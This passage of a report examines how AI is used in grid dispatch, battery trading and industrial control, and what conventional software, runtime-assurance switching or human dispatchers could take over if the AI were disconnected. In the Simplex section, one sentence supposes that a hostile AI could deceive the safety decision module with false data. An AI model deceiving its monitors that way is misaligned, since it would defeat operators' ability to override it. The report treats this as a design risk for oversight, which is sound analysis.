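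AI can also propose an operating decision for another system to check. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory assessment, describes this arrangement for optimal power flow, a form of economic dispatch that models the network in detail. A neural network trained on past solutions proposes an answer much faster than a conventional solver could. A physics-based program then checks whether the answer would overload a line or push voltage out of range.

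The checking program may be able to reject a bad set of outputs without being able to find a good one, so an operator replacing the neural network would also need a conventional solver, which could run less often, or a dispatcher with a list of plants in order of cost. This fallback should cost little to keep as long as the utility still has the solver that produced the training data.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that rely on conventional software in a similar way. According to Khuhro, an agent looks for overloaded lines and abnormal voltages, considers which generators could relieve them, and calls an ordinary power-flow program to do the calculations. It then reruns contingency analysis to test its recommendation. The laboratory gives the agents these tools partly because language models sometimes invent categories of grid data. Utilities therefore have a reason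 to maintain the older programs, since the agents cannot work properly without them.

AI may make its most independent decisions in battery trading. A battery's owner makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and where the market sets prices every five minutes, the decision can change 288 times a day. Stewart and colleagues list Fluence's Mosaic and Dexter Energy among the commercial products that use AI for trading or bidding. The AI's control is limited because the market operator's software chooses which bids to accept and the battery's electronics prevent overcharging.

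If an owner removed a battery's trading software, a simple rule could replace it, such as charging at midday and discharging in the early evening. The battery would probably earn less, but it would still work. However, if a single product traded for 5 GW of batteries and had to be shut down just before the evening peak, the grid operator could lose more capacity than it had planned for, even though each owner had a good fallback.

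Virtual power plants raise the same problem on a smaller scale. These are large groups of home batteries, car chargers, thermostats and other devices that software coordinates as though they were one plant. GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken all sell AI tools for this. If one of these tools controlled 50,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, a total of 250 MW, dispatchers could not replace it by phoning every household. But each battery could follow a schedule stored in its memory, or a conventional program could send them all the same instruction. Either method would have to be in place before the AI was disconnected. The assessment by Stewart and colleagues names the products, which is evidence that vendors offer this kind of control, but it does not establish how often customers let them act without approval.

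### Direct control of equipment

Stewart and colleagues find that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation, but they point to Entergy Louisiana as a successful case. The utility uses smart meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults.

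This example combines predicting transformer failures, which advises repair crews, with rerouting power, which is direct control. Utilities can also reroute power automatically with fixed rules, and the reported total does not separate the contribution of those rules from that of machine learning. If Entergy turned the AI off, its relays would still disconnect faulty equipment, and dispatchers could send crews once customers lost power. Local outages would be more frequent and last longer, but the account gives no reason to think the utility would lose control of its network.

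AI systems can also control power lines directly to prevent wildfires. Stewart and colleagues describe sensors and AI models that detect dangerous conditions near lines in places such as California. If the fire risk is high, the system can cut off a line or change its protection settings. Utilities already have a cruder alternative, which is to switch off lines in advance when the forecast is for dry weather and high winds. Without the AI, they could still prevent fires by making these shutdowns wider or longer, but more customers would lose power.

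The clearest case of AI replacing human control is at a chemical plant. In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR let an AI controller run part of a distillation column for 35 days. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give the best results. It adjusted valves to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. The controller stayed in use after the test, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in 2023.

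The controller replaced manual work. According to the two companies, experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not handle this part of the column. This makes it a stronger example of replacement than most AI on power grids. If ENEOS removed the AI, it would have no earlier program to switch back to and would need operators who still knew how to work the valves.

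The AI controls the distillation column directly, and human operators can take over, at least while they stay in practice. The rest of the plant has conventional controls. Operators can usually shut down a column if nobody can run it properly, but a grid operator has no equally harmless way to stop. The evidence comes from the company that sells the controller and a customer that adopted it, and neither had much reason to publicise difficulties.

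China could offer a stronger test. Its two main grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, have both developed large AI models for the electricity industry and promoted their use in dispatch. A provincial control centre that let AI issue commands without a dispatcher's approval and had shut down its earlier dispatch software would be much closer to sole AI control than any of the American utilities described here.

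### From pilot to production

AI advice is spreading quickly by the standards of the electricity industry. In July 2025 the trade publication Smart Energy International, in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform*, described the pilot as the first use of AI by an American grid operator to streamline its processes. Staff were then testing four agents separately, and OATI hoped to integrate them by December. By the 2026 conference, roughly a year later, the agents had moved from pilot to nightly use.

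The evidence dated 2026 does not show a similar move from advice to control. In February 2026, *Here, at last* (2026), the programme for the industry conference DISTRIBUTECH, noted that market-ready grid AI had mostly been limited to easy applications such as customer chatbots. EPRI's tools in March were assistants and prototypes. In July, Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI to help manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up studies of new grid connections. This funding may lead to deployments later, but it does not show that operators have handed over control.

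Engineers have practical reasons to limit AI to giving advice. Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of AI failing or being attacked in different roles, placing autonomous grid control in the highest category and predictive maintenance in the lowest. They rated the consequences of *not* using AI as only moderate for autonomous control but high for fault detection. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a cautious utility would use AI to find faults long before letting it control the grid.

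The same assessment also argues for wider use of AI. It expects grids to become too complex for people alone to manage in real time, so refusing AI would make decisions slower and poorer. If this is right, human operators will become a less adequate fallback even if utilities keep every dispatcher. The assessment recommends that utilities keep a manual override, return to conservative rules or human control when an AI behaves oddly, and never make one AI agent solely responsible for a critical function. Some utilities already run separate "watchdog" programs that check an AI's input data and processing time. However, the laboratory found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector that would make such safeguards compulsory.

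Wilden (2026) also reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI had read, what it had done, or why. Such poor records are a good reason not to let AI operate a circuit breaker. They would also make an AI adviser harder to remove safely, since staff would not know which of their earlier decisions to check.

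Vendors of older control systems have a commercial reason to emphasise them. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), a representative of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control systems. Siemens Energy sells such systems, but the argument also fits how other companies have introduced AI so far.

### What regulators know

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted standards. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission was worried about hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", among other problems. Utilities must then report twice a year, according to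 The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), which describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country.

The known uses of AI are mostly advisory. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify equipment problems and improve its maps. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation near power lines. Staff did all of these jobs before AI and could do them without it again, given more time and more inspections.

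An inventory would be most useful for judging leverage if it recorded what each system can control and what would replace it. The commission's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a drone-image classifier and a program that opens circuit breakers would each count as one use. A utility with 50 advisory tools could depend far less on AI than one with a single AI controller and no fallback.

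Small utilities may be the hardest to assess. Stewart and colleagues write that they tend to buy finished products and have little power to make vendors change them. They are also less closely regulated than large utilities, and many have moved quickly to cloud software. AI could therefore reach a small utility through an update to software it already uses. AI may also spread into equipment outside the control room. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Possible uses include voltage control and fault detection.

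### Whether older systems are disappearing

The documented American projects mostly add AI to older systems. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, is working with Hitachi on AI for the studies that determine how a new power plant would affect the network. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to shorten them by up to 80 per cent. Applicants will still be able to choose the conventional process, according to Stewart and colleagues, so engineers will be able to compare the AI with it and return to it if necessary.

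None of the American accounts describes a grid operator replacing its dispatch software, energy management system or control-room staff with AI. This is limited evidence, because vendors have little reason to advertise that a customer can no longer manage without their product, but it is consistent with the project details. California's reviewers still use the outage-management software, and agents such as those at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory need conventional programs to do their calculations.

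Companies that adopt AI may lose the staff who can do the work manually before they lose the conventional software. The clearest example in the electricity industry is in customer service, where a chatbot at the British supplier Octopus Energy was handling 44 per cent of enquiries, work equivalent to that of 250 people. Octopus could lose that chatbot without interrupting anyone's power supply. A grid operator that replaced its outage analysts with AI would still have the software for a manual review, but it might struggle to find eight people who knew how to do one.

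## Conventional software in the AI's place

Conventional software controlled grid frequency and scheduled power plants decades before anyone proposed using AI to control a grid. Its methods range from short sets of rules to optimisation problems with thousands of variables. The more capable methods need more data and a more accurate model of the grid.

### Rules, feedback and prediction

A fixed rule links a condition to an action without calculating the consequences. A traffic light, for example, might stay green for 40 seconds whatever the traffic. Engineers can check such a rule in minutes, and it runs on very cheap hardware. But it responds the same way on unusual days as on ordinary ones.

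Feedback control responds to an error, which is the difference between a measurement and its target. The commonest kind is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

*u* = *K*<sub>p</sub> × *e* + *K*<sub>i</sub> × ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*<sub>d</sub> × d*e*/d*t*

Here *e* is the error, *u* is the correction, and engineers choose the three *K* values. Suppose *K*<sub>p</sub> = 0.5 and *K*<sub>i</sub> = 0.1 per second, and an area is 100 MW short of power. The first term adds 50 MW at once. The second term adds another 10 MW for every second that the shortage stays at 100 MW, so the correction keeps growing until the error disappears. The third term depends on how fast the error is changing and helps prevent overshooting.

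AGC works much like this, with the area control error as *e*. A PID controller needs no model of the grid, but it reacts only after an error has appeared and usually handles one quantity at a time. It does not suit some processes, such as JSR's distillation column.

A model predictive control (MPC) program uses equations to predict how the system would respond to different sequences of actions over the next few minutes or hours. It chooses the best sequence that stays within the limits, carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. An MPC program could chill water before a hot afternoon, whereas a PID controller would react only after the temperature rose.

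Model predictive control (MPC) works well only if its equations describe the grid accurately. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, argues that MPC usually assumes the grid's behaviour is linear and unchanging. This assumption is becoming less accurate as inverters replace spinning generators.

### Dispatch and commitment as optimisation problems

Economic dispatch is commonly a linear program, a problem in which the cost and the limits contain only constant multiples of the unknowns. If plant *i* produces *P*<sub>*i*</sub> megawatts at *c*<sub>*i*</sub> dollars per megawatt-hour, the program minimises

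Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub>

subject to these constraints:

- Σ *P*<sub>*i*</sub> = *D*. Total output equals demand.
- *P*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>min</sup> ≤ *P*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *P*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>max</sup>. Each plant stays within its range.
- |*P*<sub>*i*</sub> − *P*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>previous</sup>| ≤ *R*<sub>*i*</sub>. No plant changes its output by more than *R*<sub>*i*</sub> in one step.
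- −*F*<sub>*l*</sub> ≤ Σ *h*<sub>*ln*</sub> (*G*<sub>*n*</sub> − *D*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ *F*<sub>*l*</sub>. The flow on line *l* stays within its limit *F*<sub>*l*</sub>. *G*<sub>*n*</sub> and *D*<sub>*n*</sub> are generation and demand at point *n* of the network, and *h*<sub>*ln*</sub> is the share of a megawatt added there that flows along the line.

A solver either finds the cheapest combination of outputs or proves that no combination satisfies every constraint. If none does, dispatchers know they must relax a limit or shed load.

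The linear version ignores voltage and reactive power. The full problem, called AC optimal power flow, is nonlinear and can take much longer to solve on a large network. Operators therefore often settle for the linear approximation, as Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a comparison of machine-learning methods for dispatch. Staff then have to check that the solution keeps voltages within range.

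Unit commitment adds decisions that cannot be fractions, since a plant is either on or off. This makes it a mixed-integer program. Let *u*<sub>*it*</sub> be 1 if plant *i* is on in hour *t* and 0 if it is off, and let *v*<sub>*it*</sub> be 1 if the plant starts in that hour. If *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hourly cost of keeping the plant on and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the cost of starting it, the program minimises

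Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*c*<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*it*</sub> + *n*<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*it*</sub> + *s*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*it*</sub>)

subject to these constraints, along with minimum running times and the network limits:

- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*it*</sub> = *D*<sub>*t*</sub>. Output equals demand in every hour.
- *u*<sub>*it*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>min</sup> ≤ *P*<sub>*it*</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>*it*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>max</sup>. A plant that is off produces nothing.
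- *v*<sub>*it*</sub> ≥ *u*<sub>*it*</sub> − *u*<sub>*i*,*t*−1</sub>. Switching a plant on counts as a start.
- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*it*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>max</sup> ≥ *D*<sub>*t*</sub> + *S*<sub>*t*</sub>. The plants that are on could also supply a reserve of *S*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Even three plants over 24 hours allow 2<sup>72</sup> on-off timetables, or about 4.7 billion trillion. Solvers use a method called branch and bound to avoid trying them all. The solver first allows fractions, such as 0.4 of a plant. This gives an easy linear problem, whose lowest cost is never higher than that of the best real timetable. The solver then solves the problem with one plant fixed on and again with it fixed off, and splits each case again in the same way. It discards any branch whose lowest possible cost is above that of a timetable it has already found.

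The method also measures how much better the answer could still be, so an operator in a hurry could stop the solver once it had found a timetable within 1 per cent of the lowest possible cost.

### What it costs to revert

Suppose three plants serve a region. Plant A offers 400 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, B offers 400 MW at $35, and C offers 300 MW at $60. An AI controller recalculates the line flows every few minutes and can use all of B's output. The fallback is a linear program that relies on an older network study, so engineers have limited B to 200 MW as a precaution. All three plants are running and can adjust their output freely.

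When demand is 700 MW, the AI takes 400 MW from A and 300 MW from B, which costs 400 × 20 + 300 × 35 = $18,500 an hour. The fallback takes 400 MW from A, 200 MW from B and 100 MW from C, which costs 400 × 20 + 200 × 35 + 100 × 60 = $21,000 an hour, or about 14 per cent more.

| Demand | AI's hourly cost | Fallback's hourly cost | Effect of reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | $15,000 | $15,000 | None |
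| 700 MW | $18,500 | $21,000 | $2,500 more |
| 800 MW | $22,000 | $27,000 | $5,000 more |
| 900 MW | $28,000 | $33,000 | $5,000 more |
| 1,050 MW | $37,000 | $33,000 | 150 MW of demand without supply |

Reverting to the fallback costs only money until demand exceeds 900 MW, the most the fallback can supply. At 1,050 MW, the AI can still serve everyone, but the fallback would have to disconnect 150 MW, a seventh of the demand. The fallback's bill is lower at that level only because it supplies less electricity. The region could pay an extra $5,000 an hour for a month, about $3.6 million, far more easily than it could go without 150 MW on a winter evening.

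Engineers could remove this shortage without matching the AI. If a new network study allowed them to raise B's limit from 200 to 350 MW, the fallback could supply exactly 1,050 MW, enough to give everyone power but with no operating margin.

The fallback's capacity also depends on what the AI was doing before it was disconnected. When demand is 700 MW, the AI does not need plant C and might have switched it off to save money. If C takes four hours to start, the fallback begins with 600 MW and is 100 MW short, although demand is well below the fallback's usual limit. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep C warm on days when the AI does not need it, which may cost money even if nobody ever uses the fallback.

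### Automatic handover and the Simplex architecture

When control has to pass within seconds, staff don't have time to weigh the consequences and choose when to switch. Engineers can automate the handover with the Simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller performs well but is too complicated to verify. Engineers verify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

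*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines when the switch must happen. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits from that state onward. Only some admissible states are recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

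The decision module therefore has to switch before the system leaves the recoverable set, rather than wait for the system to break a limit. A common approach is to shrink the set by a safety margin based on the system's maximum rate of change and the time between checks.

Take the grid from the swing-equation example, whose frequency was falling at 0.375 Hz per second towards load shedding at 48.8 Hz. Suppose that the baseline controller needs two seconds to bring in enough reserve power to stop the fall. Assuming that frequency goes on falling at the same rate:

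1. It drops by 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 Hz while the reserve power is arriving.
2. The baseline controller must therefore take over at 48.8 + 0.75 = 49.55 Hz or above.
3. If the decision module checks every 0.2 seconds, frequency can drop another 0.075 Hz between checks, so the module should switch at 49.625 Hz.

A module that waited until 49.3 Hz would act too late, even though the grid would still be 0.5 Hz above the limit, because load shedding would begin in 1.3 seconds and the reserve power would need two seconds. A slower fallback can recover from fewer states, so the operator must interrupt the AI sooner.

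Designers have several ways to decide when to switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a method that predicts the state one control step ahead and switches to the baseline controller if the advanced controller's action would take the system out of the safe region. The baseline controller then keeps control for a minimum time so that the system settles before the advanced controller resumes. Without this wait, control could keep switching back and forth between the two.

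Other designs do more of the checking during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. An operator could then use MPC as a fallback even if nobody could prove in advance that it is always safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes variants that use a stored safe sequence of commands if the check takes too long. Every design's switching rule depends on how well engineers know the recoverable set, which is difficult to map for a large grid.

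The baseline controller may have a much easier job than the one it replaces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its baseline controller performs one brief, predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up, after which the pilot can resume the flight. A grid's baseline controller, however, has to keep supplying customers for as long as the AI is disconnected.

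The safety guarantee also assumes that the backup is working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and baseline controller must both run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the AI, an operating system crash could disable all three. Separate hardware reduces this risk, but a hostile AI might still deceive the decision module with false data.

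### A grid controller that reverts to ordinary AGC

Shamseldein's controller applies this kind of handover to adjusting generators. Its AI is a decision transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. Shamseldein trained it on 12 hours of simulated records from an ordinary PID controller with random noise added to its actions. This let the AI learn from a variety of good and bad decisions without experimenting on a grid.

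The controller repeats these steps every tenth of a second:

1. The AI proposes new outputs for 48 generators, using the previous 3.2 seconds of data.
2. A limit check caps the change at each generator at 300 MW, estimates the resulting line flows, and rejects a proposal that would overload a line or push voltage out of range.
3. A simplified simulation applies the swing equation to the next second. It rejects the proposal if frequency would fall to the load-shedding level of 59.4 Hz or change by more than 0.5 Hz per second.
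4. If either check fails, a PID controller performing ordinary AGC sets the generators' outputs for that step.

Shamseldein tested the design on a 140-point simulation of the grid in north-eastern North America. Wind turbines replaced the 14 largest generators in the simulation, which reduced the energy stored in spinning machines. The controller went through 20 episodes with random changes in demand and two emergencies, each lasting 40 seconds.

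The checks rejected 0.78 per cent of the AI's proposals. The AI reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99 per cent compared with ordinary AGC, but AGC had left only 0.26 megawatt-seconds of error, which is negligible on a grid of this size. The lowest frequency was the same with both. The AI's dispatch cost about 2 per cent more, though costs varied much more than that between episodes. On these measures, an operator who gave up the AI would lose very little.

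The fallback took over more often when the grid differed from the one in the training data. With the original generators' stored energy restored, the checks rejected 99.9 per cent of proposals, so ordinary AGC ran the grid almost alone. The accumulated error was still only 0.13 megawatt-seconds, and no limit was broken.

These results are weaker evidence about emergencies. The simulator forces supply and demand to balance at every step, which keeps frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller is used. Shamseldein also tried to test the failure of 20 major power lines, but the power-flow program could not find a solution for 19 of them. All the data were synthetic.

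The second check also treats the grid as a single machine, so it cannot detect oscillations between regions, like those that preceded the Iberian blackout. In a separate mathematical analysis, ordinary AGC more than doubled the damping of the main oscillation, while the AI produced no detectable improvement. An operator might therefore do better to return to AGC during an oscillation, even if the AI had passed both checks.

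### Fallbacks for cooling and traffic

Google has used a similar fallback in working facilities. In 2016 it introduced an AI that recommended ways to save energy in data-centre cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a successor that controlled the equipment directly. According to Cooling Post, the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It then chose the actions expected to use the least energy within its safety limits.

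Google's computers checked each of the AI's actions twice, first in the cloud and then in the data centre's own control system. Staff could turn off the AI at any time, and the control system would go back to the on-site rules that had run the cooling before. Google called this transfer seamless, according to 9to5Google, but described no case in which the AI had failed during a heatwave.

The AI's energy saving grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months, so returning to the rules would have raised energy use by more and more. If cooling used 100 kW under the rules and 70 kW under the AI, going back would increase consumption by 43 per cent. The rules could still cool the building, as they had before, but might not if the company had used the savings to install more servers.

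*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) specifies fallbacks for several city services. An electricity operator would return to dispatch rules that keep the grid secure if any one component fails, and would rotate power cuts while sparing clinics and lifts. Traffic lights would follow a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulated street grid of 16 junctions, the traffic fallback added 6 seconds to the average vehicle's delay and cut the median pedestrian's wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds. Some of this difference came from the change of goal, since the original controller favoured vehicles. Even so, the result suggests that a city could run its traffic lights by timetable for a long time with little added delay for vehicles.

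### Learned and conventional dispatch

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests whether machine learning can match a conventional dispatch solver, whose results serve as the correct answers. On a 118-point power network under ordinary conditions, a neural network's average error in plant output was 0.3 per cent. When the researchers tested it without retraining on a heavily loaded power network with different operating limits, the error rose to 87 per cent. In the linear version of the problem, the error rose from 0.7 to 78 per cent.

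Only two of the methods kept violations low under heavy load, and both ran conventional optimisation after the neural network's prediction. These two methods also received the new limits, which the trained networks did not, so the comparison partly measures how easily each method takes in new information. This matters in an emergency because engineers can enter a changed line limit into a conventional solver and rerun it.

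The more thorough of the two methods took about 1.6 seconds per case on a 300-point network, compared with 0.02 seconds for the neural network alone. An operator that dispatches plants every five minutes can easily wait that long. More seriously, the method's optimisation step failed to find a solution in 108 of the 1,000 test cases on the 300-point network. An operator would need a fallback for those cases, such as the linear approximation or the previous setpoints.

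A low-cost dispatch can still be unsafe. Simple linear regression came within 0.003 per cent of the correct cost on the 300-point network but broke network limits, because it assigned the wrong output to individual plants.

AI can also speed up a conventional solver without taking its place. The method in *Learning Interior Point Method Central Path Projection for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses machine learning to skip some of the solver's slow steps, then checks the answer with a conventional step. An operator could remove the learned component and run the full calculation, which would take longer.

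### Rearranging the network

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching other lines or by regrouping the connections inside a substation. This is cheap, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the grid. Since 2019, researchers have compared automatic controllers for this task in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which controllers must prevent blackouts on a simulated grid.

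The 2020 competition gave a controller 0 if it did no better than taking no action and 80 if it completed every week-long scenario. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, report that a learned controller from the Chinese technology company Baidu won the track with varying amounts of renewable energy, scoring 51.06. A simple expert system, which simulated up to 200 promising actions and used the results to choose among them, came second with 49.32. In the other track, where an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, Baidu won again with 59.26, and the best entry without machine learning came fifth with 41.38.

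Every top-ten controller in both tracks, including the learned ones, ran simulations before acting. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), which sets out the design of a later competition, describes an example controller that first tries obvious steps, such as reconnecting a line. It uses its neural network only if those steps do not help, because simple rules keep the simulated grid running well most of the time.

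Learned controllers have improved since then. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested one that searches through sequences of future actions on a grid with 14 substations. It kept the grid running for 98.43 per cent of the available time, compared with 10.5 per cent if nobody intervened. A version that searched without guidance from a learned policy or value function still reached about 90 per cent. Much of that version's success evidently came from simulating the consequences of each action, though training played some part, so it was not a purely conventional controller.

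Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, made a more direct comparison with a conventional method. On two grids, they compared a learned controller with a program that simulated every available action one step ahead and chose the best:

- With 14 substations and 209 possible actions, both methods kept the grid running for the full week and earned almost exactly the same score.
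- With 36 substations and about 67,000 actions, the learned controller earned 94.6 per cent of the program's score. It needed 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 184 for the program.

The learned controller was therefore about 200 times faster but slightly worse. Its speed would help little here, because each step represents five minutes of grid operation. It could matter much more on a national grid with thousands of substations, where simulating every action might take longer than the operator can wait.

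On a simulated 118-substation grid, Dogoulis and Cordy replaced the exhaustive program with a specialised, not purely conventional controller adapted from a competition winner. Neither it nor the new learned controller came close to keeping the grid running for the full week of 2,017 steps. The specialised controller lasted an average of 718 steps, and the learned controller lasted 435.

An operator that lost its AI could also rearrange the network less often. Before these controllers existed, operators mostly relieved overloaded lines by changing the output of power plants or curtailing renewable energy. Zetto and colleagues describe these methods as effective but expensive. As in the three-plant example, the fallback would cost more, and it would work only while enough suitable generation was available.

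### Trains on a simulated railway

Conventional planning won by a larger margin in Flatland, a simplified railway simulator that Swiss Federal Railways helped create. Controllers must bring as many trains as possible to their stations despite random breakdowns. Trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on can block each other permanently.

The winning planner in the 2020 competition ranked the trains, found the shortest path for the first, and planned each of the others around the paths already chosen. It then repeatedly replanned small groups of trains and kept the changes that reduced total travel time. When a train broke down, the planner replanned the trains due to use the same switches and crossings later. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports that this planner scored 297.5 points and brought 98.6 per cent of trains to their destinations. The best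 machine-learning entry scored 214.2 and brought in 78.5 per cent.

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer learned controller that does better in heavy traffic. One model decides when trains depart, and another chooses their routes. With 7 or 10 trains, the 2020 winner's method still brought the most to their destinations. With 80 trains, the learned controller did best, although only about half the trains arrived. It held trains back to prevent blockages, and on average no more than four were stuck.

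The test conditions help explain the change. Castagna and colleagues made every train travel at full speed, which shortened the time available and raised the peak number of active trains from about 46 to 64. The older method was designed for trains of different speeds, and its results fell substantially under the new setting. The comparison therefore shows that the learned controller handles this kind of congestion better, but not that conventional planning fails on busy railways in general.

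A railway that had to return to conventional planning could also cancel some services. The older method worked well in these tests when there were few trains, so cancellations might reduce traffic to a level the method could handle. Passengers and freight customers would lose some trains, but the rest could keep running.

### Work with no conventional equivalent

Some AI controllers do jobs that no earlier system did. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, trained one to adjust how easily current flows along individual power lines after a fault. On a simplified British grid, it reduced frequency fluctuations by about 53 per cent on average over 105 line faults, compared with no control at all. That comparison doesn't show how well a conventional controller would do. The researchers consider conventional optimisation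 too demanding for choosing the regulators' locations and settings together.

Removing such a controller would return the grid to the way it ran before. That would be safe as long as the operator had kept its old operating margin. If the operator had used the extra stability to run the lines closer to their limits, it would have to reduce the flows before disconnecting the AI.

Conventional software falls short more clearly in reading free text. An outage request might include the note "line can return in two hours unless the crane is up". A keyword search could find "return" and "two hours" but would probably miss that the crane could delay the line's return. A dispatch solver cannot use such a note until somebody turns it into a number or a constraint, as the California ISO's analysts did before the AI arrived. An operator short of analysts could instead require companies to fill in fixed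 fields, such as the normal return time, the longest possible return time and the reason for the difference. Conventional software could process those fields, but it would still miss anything the form had no field for.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue in *Assured Autonomy* (2025) that instructing a language model to respect a hard limit, such as the capacity of a line, cannot guarantee that it will. The model produces a plausible answer that may break the limit, whereas an optimisation program includes the limit as a constraint. They give the example of a supply-chain game that pairs a natural-language interface with a conventional decision engine.

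This division of work would also make a language model easier to remove from a grid. Staff could disconnect the interface and type the demand forecasts, outages and line limits into the solver themselves, as long as someone had kept the solver and its network data up to date. If the language model had been choosing the setpoints as well, staff would first have to find a solver to do that.

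## Human dispatchers in the AI's place

An operator that disconnected an AI controller might have no solver ready, or none that it trusted. Dispatchers would then have to decide themselves how much each plant should produce, and give the instructions by telephone. They could probably manage for a while on a grid of large power stations, because a few calls can change output by a large amount. Directing thousands of small batteries this way would be much harder.

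### Working without the control-room software

Dispatchers' response depends on what has failed. If automatic generation control stops, they can ask most plants to hold their output steady and telephone a few flexible ones to adjust theirs as demand changes. If a substation's remote terminal unit fails, they can no longer monitor or operate the equipment there remotely, but they can send staff to read the instruments and report back.

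The loss of the state estimator is less visible. Dispatchers still have direct measurements, but they lose the calculated values for places without meters. Contingency analysis stops too, so they rely on limits from earlier studies, prepared plans for particular failures, and larger reserves.

Losing SCADA would probably do the most damage, according to a reference document in NERC's *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024), a set of papers for its technical committee. Without it, dispatchers could not see whether breakers were open or closed, and could not operate them remotely. Automatic generation control (AGC) and the state estimator would also lose their data.

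Power plants can keep a grid in balance for a time even if they cannot reach the control room. Under a guideline in NERC's *RSTC Agenda June 11 2024* (2024), plant staff who lose all data and voice links work out the grid's frequency from the speed of their own turbine. If a turbine turns 3,600 times a minute at 60 Hz, a fall of 0.1 Hz slows it by six revolutions a minute, which staff can read on an instrument that shows single revolutions.

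In the eastern North American grid, staff would then follow these rules:

- Within 0.1 Hz of normal, they leave the plant's output alone.
- Between 0.1 and 0.2 Hz from normal, they change output by about 1 per cent of the plant's rating per minute, and stop once frequency is back within 0.1 Hz.
- Beyond 0.2 Hz, every plant that can respond does so as fast as it safely can.
- If frequency keeps falling, hydroelectric plants go to full output at 59.7 Hz and quick-starting plants start below 59.6 Hz. Automatic load shedding begins at 59.5 Hz.

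A 500 MW plant would therefore add 5 MW a minute at 59.85 Hz. Forty such plants would together add 200 MW a minute without their staff speaking to each other. The slow rate makes them less likely to all overshoot together. The rules also work if the grid has split into islands, which plant staff might have no way of knowing.

Frequency doesn't show whether a particular line is overloaded, and the method's rules don't account for cost. The rules work only if enough generation is running or plant staff can start it themselves. NERC wrote the guideline for staffed plants with spinning generators. It could apply to a solar farm or battery with manual controls, but only if somebody was there to use them.

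### Control-room failures in North America

Control rooms lose some of their software fairly often. NERC counted 88 failures of energy management system (EMS) functions in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median failure lasted 60 minutes in the first two years and 62.5 minutes in the third. None of the failures led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply.

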